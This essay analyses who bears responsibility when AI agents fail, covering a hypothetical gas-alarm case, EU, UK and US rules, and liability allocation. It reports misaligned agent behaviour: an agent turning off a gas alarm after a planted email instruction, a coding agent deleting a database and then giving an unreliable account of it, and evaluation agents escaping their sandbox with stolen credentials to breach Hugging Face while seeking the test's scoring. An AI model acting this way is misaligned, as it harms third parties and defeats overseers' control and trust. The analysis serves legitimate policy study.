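The study was designed to make failure easy. The agents had unrestricted access to their computers' command line and could rewrite their own instructions, and some had administrator rights. The eleven cases were selected, so they don't show how often such failures occur, and the agents resisted some other attacks, including a request to help send emails under a false identity. But the cases show that an operator can't rely on an agent's own account of its work.

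Detailed logs are a poor substitute because, as Dziemian and colleagues note, they are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A useful review needs a short summary, which the integrator's software should draw from the affected systems and not from the agent. In the gas alarm case, this could be a daily message from the alarm controller that detection in the boiler room is off. The integrator would have to set this up only once, while the operator's staff would need time every day to read the logs carefully.

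Operators also have a reason not to monitor closely. Reed and colleagues point out that detailed monitoring can give a regulator evidence against the firm that did it, while a firm that monitors little can plausibly say it didn't know.

*Agents of Chaos* also treats accountability for these failures as an unresolved question for lawyers, policymakers and researchers. Shapira and colleagues distinguish between the provider, which supplies the model; the owner, who configures and controls the agent; and non-owners, who only interact with it. Suppose a non-owner persuades the agent to delete the owner's files. The non-owner made the request, the owner gave the agent the power to carry it out, and the provider trained a model that complied. The owner here is both integrator and operator, and uses free software called OpenClaw, whose makers are not covered by the three roles.

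### An industry attempt to match controls to roles

In May 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, published its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework*. The framework divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform and model. It describes eight roles and states that each component should have exactly one accountable party, though others may do some of the work.

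In CoSAI's example, a customer-service chatbot leaks personal data after someone plants instructions. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such instructions and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers from each other, and the application developer for guardrails and access controls. The organisation using the chatbot is accountable for classifying its data and deciding what the chatbot may access. The firms then discuss which layer's controls failed and who must fix them, which is more productive than arguing over a single culprit.

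This division works fairly well for the gas alarm. The model developer documented the weakness, as it should. The integrator, CoSAI's application developer, is accountable for combining radiators and alarms in one permission, and the property company for opening the whole control system to the agent. CoSAI also wants more evidence from organisations whose agents act largely alone, including regular reviews of permissions and a monthly test of the emergency stop. A review that listed every device would probably have shown that the agent could reach the alarms.

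The framework is less convincing on three points. First, none of its eight roles fits the tool supplier, whose connector did not identify which devices were gas alarms. Second, it assigns connections to outside tools to the application developer, but only the property company knew the devices included alarms, and the framework's classification rules mainly concern data rather than equipment. Third, the platform provider and the application developer share accountability for the behaviour of highly autonomous agents, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of exactly one accountable party. This wouldn't matter in the gas alarm case if the integrator had built its own platform, but many integrators use someone else's.

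The framework also sets no consequences for a firm that neglects its part, because CoSAI leaves these to law and contracts. On its own, the framework does not ensure that anyone checks whether firms meet their duties.

### Who knows, who controls and who must be told

Often one firm can see a danger and another can remove it most cheaply. Preventing each failure therefore requires a warning as well as a precaution, and some of the most useful warnings must go upstream, from the operator to the integrator.

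| Failure | Who knows | Who controls | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misjudges or takes an unacceptable shortcut | Developer knows the tendency; operator knows what a mistake would cost | Developer reduces it through training; integrator sets fixed limits | Integrator: the model's known failures, and the limits the operator needs |
| Agent obeys planted instructions | Developer knows the test results; integrator knows what the agent reads | Developer makes attacks harder; integrator removes or blocks dangerous actions | Integrator: which safeguards do not come with the model. Operator: that an email can steer the agent |
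| Permissions are too broad | Tool supplier and integrator know what a permission allows; operator knows what is connected | Tool supplier offers narrow permissions; integrator uses them; operator grants as few as possible | Operator: everything the permission covers. Integrator: which devices or data are critical |
| Operator sets a poor goal or skips review | Operator | Operator; integrator through safe defaults and clear reports | Operator: what each approval step prevents, and what the agent actually did |
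| Sound components fail together | Often no one beforehand; integrator after testing the whole agent | Integrator through testing; tool supplier by making actions reversible | Integrator: changes to any component or to the operator's systems. Other customers: failures found elsewhere |

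## What do current AI rules require of each party?

The European Union's AI Act already makes some of these warnings compulsory by requiring model developers to tell integrators what their models can and can't do. But the Act's main safety duties for integrators and operators don't start until December 2027, and they cover only "high-risk" systems, a category that probably excludes many agents. Singapore, Britain and some American states have taken other approaches, but none of their AI rules requires anyone to coordinate safety across a whole agent.

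### Model developers in the EU

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to developers anywhere in the world that supply the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to the firms that build on its model. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose "systemic" risks, according to *Article 53*, a summary of these rules by the technology consultancy INNOQ.

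The information must give integrators a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. Gardhouse and colleagues find this standard too vague, because a developer could report that its model does well on most tasks, add general caveats and arguably comply. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets an integrator report a developer it believes has broken the rules. An integrator that only wants more detail would find the channel less useful, because it would have to argue that the developer's vagueness was illegal.

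In the gas alarm case, the developer would probably have met this duty, because it had published tests in which hidden instructions sometimes worked. It would not have had to warn the property company, which only used the finished agent.

Developers of the most capable models must also address systemic risks. These are risks of significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread through the many products built on a model. The developers must test their models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

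A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a developer that follows the Code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer oversee the model effectively. The developer must test the model with tools attached as well as on its own. For example, it might have an agent manage customer requests for a long period, change the conditions partway through and see whether the agent starts doing things nobody intended.

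The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its assessment. If the risk is too high, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. Independent evaluators take part in the assessment.

The Code also divides responsibility within the developer's own company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

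A developer can use the Code to help show that it complies, but regulators may still disagree. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, only official "harmonised standards" create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The briefing contradicts Gardhouse and colleagues, who write that following the Code gives a developer this presumption.

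These extra duties mainly concern large-scale harm. An injury to one tenant would not be a systemic risk, but a weakness that let attackers turn off alarms in thousands of buildings might be.

### Integrators and operators of high-risk systems

An integrator that provides a high-risk system will have to identify and manage the system's risks throughout its life. The integrator must ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions for use. It must also register the system in an EU database before selling it and report serious incidents to the authorities.

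Operators have fewer duties. According to INNOQ's *Article 26*, they must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight, train staff, keep logs for at least six months and tell the provider about risks. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 26*, the current text of these rules, requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them.

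Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned that the law requires so little of operators, who choose an agent's tools and permissions and may have the most control over the agent in use. In the gas alarm case, if the instructions told customers to switch on the approval step for safety equipment, the property company would have broken the law by leaving it off. If they only described the step as an option, the company might have complied.

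Human oversight also needs enough people to do it. Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, argues that a firm should quantify its review capacity and compare it with the amount of output to check. If an agent asks for 600 approvals a day and a careful check takes two minutes, the checks would take 20 hours. One employee on an eight-hour shift would have to approve most requests with little checking. Samsami bases the argument on four decades of research into automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it.

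### Why many agents may not be high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act for two reasons. The first is that it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment before sale. The second is that its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan.

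Software development is not on the list, so the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database would normally fall outside the high-risk class, even though it could destroy a company's data in seconds.

The list can also classify agents differently for reasons that have little to do with danger. Samsami considers a contractor that buys five agents from one supplier for a bridge repair project. The agent that allocates crews is high-risk because it profiles individual workers, but the agent that rates the bridge's condition is not, because the list of critical infrastructure leaves out bridges and buildings. Samsami concludes that firms should classify each function separately, since one purchase can put a firm in five different legal positions.

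It is unclear how the Act would classify the property company's agent. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of gas and heating, but the integrator sold this agent to organise repairs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed what counts as a safety function. Its preamble excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or efficiency. But the amended definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still includes components whose failure endangers people. A regulator could argue that the agent became such a component once it could turn off a gas alarm, and the integrator could reply that nobody intended it for that use.

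The high-risk duties depend largely on a system's intended use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, an integrator that forbids high-risk uses in its terms of service would still have these duties if its other material contradicted the terms. If advertisements for an office agent showed it ranking job applicants, for example, the agent would be high-risk whatever its terms said about recruitment.

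The draft also covers agents that providers present as suitable for almost anything. Unless the provider consistently limits the agent's purpose or excludes high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. This could bring many general-purpose agents into the high-risk class. Providers can avoid this by clearly excluding high-risk uses in every document. A customer that then adapts the agent for an excluded use may take on the provider's duties.

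The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. Even a final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

### Which duties already apply

The Digital Omnibus, adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The dates are now:

| Date | What applies | Who is mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring; duty to promote staff's understanding of AI | Integrators and operators |
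| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk | Model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission can enforce the model duties, including with fines | Integrators and operators; model developers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | Integrators and operators |
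| 2 August 2027 | Model duties extend to models that were on the market before August 2025 | Model developers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | Integrators and operators |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Integrators and operators |

The transparency duties affect any agent that deals with the public. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, providers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, and operators must disclose deepfakes. A tenant who wrote to the maintenance agent would therefore learn that it was an AI, but not that it could control the gas alarms.

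The Digital Omnibus also weakened the duty on staff knowledge of AI. Providers and operators originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers made the change because they thought the stricter duty was too heavy for some firms, especially small ones.

The postponement happened partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The quality management standard came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Small integrators would have struggled to meet a requirement for an "appropriate" level of robustness before anyone had agreed how to measure it. But operators will keep connecting agents to important systems during the delay, when neither they nor the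 integrators have these duties.

### Does the Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act treats AI as a set of fixed products, each with a stable risk and a clearly responsible firm. But an agent's risks depend on its surroundings and can change whenever someone gives it a new tool or permission. The property company's agent became much more dangerous once it had access to the control system, even if the model and software stayed the same.

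The Act's performance measures cause further problems. Accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer, but an agent allocating scarce housing assistance has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and several decisions may be defensible. Robustness is more useful because it concerns how the agent behaves as conditions change. But the Act mostly addresses technical faults, and its remedies, such as backup systems, do little about an agent that works without faults but pursues its goal by unacceptable means.

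Responsibility is also less clear in practice than in the Act. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, describes real supply chains as often far more complex than the Act's roles. Tool suppliers' main duty is to cooperate with providers of high-risk systems through written agreements. Providers must report a serious incident if they can link it to their system, but each firm may hold only part of the evidence.

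Some of this criticism is too harsh. The Act requires providers to manage risk throughout a system's life and has rules for substantial modifications. Its definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines call for assessing complex and agentic systems as a whole, which should stop an integrator from avoiding the rules by splitting an agent into parts that each look harmless. The Code of Practice also requires developers to test their models as agents, as Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge.

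The Digital Omnibus also strengthened firms' duty to cooperate with each other. If one firm turns another's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

Dividing duties by role is easier to defend than the high-risk list. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation of businesses that use AI should also reach the suppliers whose choices create the risk, and the Act already does this to some extent. Lawmakers could keep this approach and define the roles more precisely. For example, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) separates firms that fine-tune a model from those that integrate it. But more precise roles won't help with an agent that falls outside the high-risk class, because most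 of the duties for integrators and operators won't apply to it.

Enforcement may be the larger problem. National authorities have strong legal powers, including unannounced inspections and, under certain conditions, access to source code, but they need staff who understand agents to use them. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, while the experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 200 people to work on the Act. Senior technical posts at the AI Office paid the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute.

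### Singapore, Britain and the United States

Singapore's framework for agents, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy from the start, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what they are responsible for. Unlike the EU's high-risk rules, this advice is as relevant to a coding agent as to one that ranks job applicants.

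*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from the same authority, IMDA, covers the parties in more detail than the EU's law. It summarises discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community and distinguishes model developers, tool providers, platform providers, system providers, deployers, end users and third parties. Because knowledge and control are split among these parties, the group suggests that each stage may need different responsibilities, but it leaves the details for further study.

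Britain relies on its general health and safety law, which sets goals without prescribing how to reach them and so applies to AI as to any other technology. The Health and Safety Executive says employers must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work and reduce the risks, including those from cyberattacks, so far as is reasonably practicable. The law also requires employers to protect people outside their workforce from risks the business creates, so a British property company would have to consider its tenants as well as its staff.

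This approach has no high-risk list that could exclude an agent, and its duties already apply. But a risk assessment depends on what the employer knows. Nobody at the property company knew that an email could steer the agent, so an assessment by the same people might have missed that risk. HSE also says that those who create a risk are best placed to manage it, which is hard to apply when several firms created the risk together. HSE regulates the supply of machinery and other products for use at work, but its published approach does not set out what developers must tell integrators or what integrators must tell operators.

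California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act both focus on large model developers. The California act, which took effect in January 2026, requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Gardhouse and colleagues see an advantage in basing duties on the developer, because regulators don't have to predict how people will use each system. The drawback is that smaller companies can also build or use dangerous agents. In the gas alarm case, neither law would give the integrator or the property company any duties.

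Some older American rules affect AI through the professionals who use it. Samsami notes that federal bridge inspection standards never mention AI but require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part throughout the inspection. A contractor can use an agent to analyse photographs, but cannot replace the team leader with it. The rule applies even to agents developed after it was written, but only in work that already requires a qualified person.

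### What construction law has that these rules lack

The EU's rules are the closest to construction law, since they give named roles to several firms and require some information to pass between them. The similarities are only partial:

| Feature of British construction law | Closest equivalent in the AI Act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for each role | Duties for model providers, system providers and deployers | Most duties for integrators and operators cover only high-risk systems |
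| Designers pass on remaining risks | Model documentation; instructions for use | Developers need not warn operators directly |
| Clients describe the site and its hazards before work starts | Operators tell providers about risks they discover | No general duty to describe connected equipment beforehand |
| Clients check the competence of those they appoint | Operators give oversight to competent people; firms support staff's understanding of AI | No general duty to check that an integrator is competent |
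| The client appoints coordinators for design and building | None; the Code of Practice assigns responsibilities only inside a model developer | Nobody has to bring together what the different firms know |

The integrator of a high-risk system comes closest to being a coordinator, because it must manage the system's risks from design to use. But this duty covers only risks it can reasonably reduce through design or by providing information, and the integrator has no authority over how the operator sets up its own equipment. Even if the Act had treated the agent as high-risk, the developer, integrator and property company could all have complied without anyone realising that an email could turn off the alarm.

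## Who pays after an AI agent causes harm?

The tenant in the gas alarm case has lost 500,000 euros and can claim it from the firms involved, even if none of them broke an AI rule. Under general liability law, the tenant can show that a firm was careless, supplied a defective product, or is legally responsible for someone else's acts. Several firms may be liable for the same injury, and the rules for dividing the compensation between them affect which firms have a reason to prevent future injuries.

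### Carelessness

To win a negligence claim, the tenant must show that a firm owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

The property company is the easiest firm to sue, because a landlord owes its tenants a duty of care and this one gave an agent control of the gas alarms with the approval step turned off. The company would reply that its staff didn't know an email could steer the agent. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about, so a business can't escape liability just because its agent was unpredictable. The paper adds that, because of published incidents of agents taking unauthorised, irreversible actions, a business using an agent ought to know that such harm is possible. On this view, the property company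 only had to foresee that an agent able to turn off a gas alarm might do so. A court might be more sympathetic to the company if it described the harm more narrowly, as an injury caused by hidden instructions in an email.

The claim against the integrator is also strong. The integrator had read the test results and still put radiators and alarms under one permission, although a separate permission would have cost little. In its defence, it would point to the approval step that its customer chose not to use. The developer had trained its model to resist hidden instructions, published the remaining failures and knew nothing about the alarms, so a court would probably find it careful enough. The tool supplier has a similar defence.

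Causation makes the claim against the developer weaker still. English courts normally ask whether the injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. Either a separate permission or a working approval step would probably have kept the alarm on. But if better training would have cut the success rate of such emails from 4% to 2%, the tenant could show only an even chance that this email would have failed. Civil courts normally require more than an even chance.

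### What English judges would probably decide

Very few cases about AI harm have reached the English courts (Mandagere, *You could be liable for not using AI*, 2026). The main guide to how judges might decide such cases is a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice. The taskforce consulted on a draft and published the final version on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately and does not bind any court.

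The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's (UKJT) main conclusion is that English law can largely deal with harm caused by AI without a special liability regime, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes this position as largely unchanged from the taskforce's draft, with more analysis of how to prove causation and of duties that a firm cannot delegate.

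The taskforce treats misuse differently from harm that an AI system causes autonomously. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that those who develop or deploy AI are likely to be liable for autonomous harm unless it was unforeseeable. They are unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses the AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a second exception, for a person who could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be before anyone was liable for its misuse.

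This distinction is hard to apply in the gas alarm case because nobody knows who wrote the line in the email. If it was an attack, the developer of a general-purpose model would have a good defence, while the integrator and the property company could both have blocked the command and might fall under the second exception. If it was an innocent mistake by the heating supplier, the case looks more like autonomous harm, and the developer would have a weaker defence. A developer might also be liable for creating a "source of danger", according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, but the taskforce expects this to be rare.

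The final statement adds ways to overcome the causation problem. According to Burges Salmon, a court may ask whether a firm "materially contributed" to the damage, even if the damage might have happened without it. Another possibility is the *Fairchild* exception, named after a 2002 case in which several employers had exposed workers to asbestos. The workers could not prove whose fibres had caused their cancer, but the court accepted that each employer had materially increased the risk. English judges have kept this exception narrow, so the tenant could not count on it against the developer.

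A victim's own carelessness can reduce the award. Pinsent Masons cites a user who ignores an AI system's instructions and warnings, or who fails to step in when errors first appear. The tenant did neither, but an operator that sues its integrator could easily face this argument. If PocketOS sued the maker of its coding agent over the lost database, it would have to explain why it left a powerful access token where the agent could find it.

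### Defective products in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, imposes strict liability, so the tenant would not have to prove carelessness. It covers software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. If the integrator put this version of the agent on the market in 2025, the tenant would have to argue that the 1985 directive covers it.

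Under the new rules, the integrator would be the manufacturer of the agent. The model is a component, so the developer would also be liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually claim from its importer or authorised representative. The property company isn't a manufacturer unless it substantially modified the agent, so the tenant would have to sue it on other grounds, such as negligence.

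A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. Cybersecurity also affects whether a product is defective, so the tenant has a good argument that an agent for booking repairs should not be able to turn off a gas alarm in response to an emailed instruction.

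It is harder to say whether the model was defective. All 13 models that Dziemian and colleagues tested obeyed some planted instructions. A court might conclude that the public isn't entitled to expect a model that never obeys them, or that the whole industry's products are less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Unless a member state has removed it, manufacturers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. That defence wouldn't help here, because the developer itself had published the weakness.

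The Directive also makes defects easier to prove, which matters to a tenant who did not know the agent existed. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

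Not every loss counts, however:

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to private property, such as a tenant's furniture | Yes |
| Loss or corruption of private data | Yes |
| Damage to property used only for business | No |
| Loss or corruption of data used for business | No |
| Damage to the defective product itself | No |
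| Purely financial loss, such as an agent's bad purchase | No |

The Directive covers the tenant's injury and the resulting loss of earnings, with no upper limit on compensation. PocketOS would get nothing under it for its deleted database. Many victims of agent failures are businesses that lose data or money, so this form of strict liability will not cover a large part of the harm that agents now cause. Those businesses will have to rely on negligence claims or their contracts.

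England hasn't adopted the new Directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the 1985 rules, and it is doubtful whether the Act covers software supplied on its own. An English tenant would therefore probably have to rely on a negligence claim.

### Responsibility for someone else's acts

The English taskforce rejects extending an employer's vicarious liability to AI agents, even though the agents do employees' jobs. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that an AI system has no legal personality, so it can't commit a wrong for which someone else would be liable.

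The property company would still be vicariously liable for an employee who carelessly left the approval step off. The tenant would only have to show that someone at the company was careless, or rely on a duty that the company could not delegate. A hospital may owe its patients such a duty, and *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) discusses how a hospital could be liable for AI harm on this basis and then seek a contribution from the developer. If a landlord's duty to keep gas equipment safe were of this kind, the property company would be liable for the integrator's carelessness even if its own staff had done everything right.

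Two North American cases, which Blycha and colleagues cite, reached results similar to vicarious liability without treating software as a person. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, which supplied software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was Workday itself, a company that can be sued and can pay. The court did not decide whether Workday was liable, but the ruling suggests that an integrator may be directly liable when it takes over a task its customer would otherwise do.

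California has since barred the airline's argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording is broad enough to cover developers, integrators and operators.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable, and a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In California, the integrator in the gas alarm case could not use the defence that the model turned off the alarm on its own. But it could argue that no reasonable integrator would have expected this, or that the property company was more to blame. Negligence cases normally depend on these arguments anyway, so the law probably changes fewer results than its wording suggests.

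### When one firm cannot pay

Suppose a court assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 50% to the integrator and 30% to the operator. Under joint and several liability, the tenant may claim the whole 500,000 euros from any of them. The tenant sues the property company, the only one of the three firms the tenant has dealt with, and the company pays in full.

The company can then claim contribution of 100,000 euros from the developer and 250,000 from the integrator. The developer pays, but the integrator is insolvent and pays nothing. The final cost to each firm depends on who has to cover the missing 250,000:

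| Party | Share of fault | Cost if all can pay | Operator covers the shortfall | Operator and developer share the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Integrator | 50% | 250,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator | 30% | 150,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |

In the last column, the two solvent firms split the shortfall in proportion to their fault, 20 to 30, so the developer pays another 100,000 and the operator another 150,000. Under German law, the remaining debtors share a shortfall. English courts must set contributions that are just and equitable under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

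Each rule has arguments in its favor. The property company chose the integrator and could have checked its finances or insurance, while the developer may have thousands of customers. But the developer also profited from supplying the integrator, and it seems harsh to make a firm with 30% of the fault pay 80% of the loss only because the tenant sued it first.

Under a third rule, several liability, each firm owes only its own share. The tenant would recover 250,000 euros and bear the rest. Joint and several liability puts the risk of insolvency on the firms at fault, which is easier to justify because the tenant had no say in choosing them. Indemnities and caps in contracts between the firms may change how much each firm pays, but they can't normally reduce what the tenant may claim.

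### How to decide who was most at fault

The shares of 20%, 50% and 30% are invented, and a real court would have to set its own by judgement. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a more systematic way to trace fault through an AI system to the people behind it. They treat how the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, what it predicts as a proxy for foresight, and how its safeguards work as a proxy for the standard of care. They then graph how the people, firms and AI systems affected one another, and use the graph to apportion culpability among developers, firms that fine-tune models, deployers and users.

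Mukherjee and Chang call this a legal fiction and don't want AI systems to become legal persons. They compare it with earlier fictions, such as a Roman rule about slaves. Slaves had no legal personality but could run a business with a fund their master provided. The master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered, but otherwise liable only up to the value of the fund. Roman courts could therefore match the master's liability to what he had authorised without giving the slave any rights or duties.

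In the gas alarm case, the first feature would contribute little, because the agent was only trying to arrange a boiler service. The second might count against the developer if records showed that the model had predicted the danger and gone ahead anyway. The third would probably matter most. On the graph, the path from the email to the alarm runs through the integrator's single permission and the operator's disabled approval step. Both firms would therefore appear more culpable than the developer, though a judge would still have to turn that ranking into percentages.

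The proposal addresses a real problem, but the problem is more serious in some areas of law than in others. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user neither chose to copy anything nor knew about it, and copyright law may require one or the other. Criminal law has a similar difficulty. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company but later charged the safety driver. Negligence does not require intent, so the tenant can sue without a proxy for intent. The English taskforce concluded that existing law is largely adequate, which also suggests that courts have less need for a new legal fiction in ordinary injury cases.

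Evidence is another difficulty. An agent's account of its reasoning can be unreliable, as the PocketOS "confession" was, so a court could draw false conclusions about what the system predicted. Blycha and colleagues doubt that ordinary legal processes can trace responsibility for agents without new technical infrastructure. They propose registering each agent to an identified legal person and checking its actions against legal rules as it works. A register would help claimants find the defendant, but the tenant in the gas alarm case already knows which firms to sue and needs to know how much each contributed.

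### Who has a reason to take precautions

Liability also gives firms a reason to prevent accidents, and a small invented model shows how much depends on the way the law divides it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an accident that costs a tenant 500,000 euros. The expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the cost, is 50,000 euros. Each firm can take one precaution:

- The developer can spend 2,000 euros on training the model to resist hidden instructions.
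- The integrator can spend 3,000 on a separate permission for alarms.
- The operator can spend 5,000 on staff to check the agent's requests.

Each precaution halves whatever chance of an accident remains. If all three firms act, the chance falls to 5%, then 2.5%, then 1.25%. The precautions cost 10,000 euros, the expected loss is 6,250, and the total of 16,250 is the lowest that any combination can achieve. Whether the firms get there depends on the liability rule:

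| Rule | Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | Nobody | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Only the operator is liable, and the firms make no contracts | Operator | 5,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Each firm pays a third of any loss | Developer and integrator | 5,000 | 12,500 | 17,500 |
| Each firm is liable if it omits its own named precaution | All three | 10,000 | 6,250 | 16,250 |

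If only the operator is liable, it pays for its own precautions, but the developer and integrator have no reason to pay for theirs, so nobody takes the cheapest precautions.

Equal shares work much better, but they still give the operator too little reason to act. Once the developer and integrator have acted, the operator's precaution would cost 5,000 euros and reduce the expected loss by another 6,250, so it is worth taking overall. But the other two firms bear two-thirds of any loss, so the operator would save only about 2,083 euros and does better by skipping the precaution.

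Economists study this as a problem of joint care, in which several parties can each make an accident less likely. Bengt Holmström proved a general version in 1982. If the members of a team divide the whole result among themselves and nobody can observe each member's effort, no division gives every member enough reason to make the best effort. The shares can't add up to more than 100%, so the members can't all bear the full effect of what they do.

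A rule based on fault avoids this problem because a careful firm pays nothing. William Landes and Richard Posner applied this reasoning in 1980 to accidents with several wrongdoers. In the model, an operator that omits its precaution while the others take theirs is the only firm at fault and faces the whole expected loss of 12,500 euros, so spending 5,000 euros on the precaution is cheaper. The same reasoning applies to the developer and the integrator.

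The drawback is that the tenant bears the remaining expected loss of 6,250 euros, since nobody was at fault. The law could make the operator pay it instead without weakening anyone's incentives. A careful operator would then expect to pay 11,250 euros, including the cost of its precaution, while a careless one would still expect to pay 12,500.

The fault rule also needs more information than the others, because somebody has to know the right precaution for each firm and be able to prove that a firm left it out. If tenants won fewer than 40% of cases, the operator would expect to pay less than 5,000 euros for omitting its precaution and would save money by leaving it out. A firm with little money is also hard to deter. If the operator could pay at most 100,000 euros before going bankrupt, its expected cost from omitting the precaution would be only 2,500 euros. In the model, each precaution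 also works equally well regardless of the others, but in practice a separate permission for alarms might make the staff's checks almost unnecessary.

### One company in every role

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the models, built the agents and their test environment, and was running them itself. Because OpenAI held every role and Hugging Face was an outside victim, there was no supply chain in which responsibility could become unclear.

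The agents were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations and should not have had internet access. They got out of their isolated environment. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). They accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, while the independent evaluator METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

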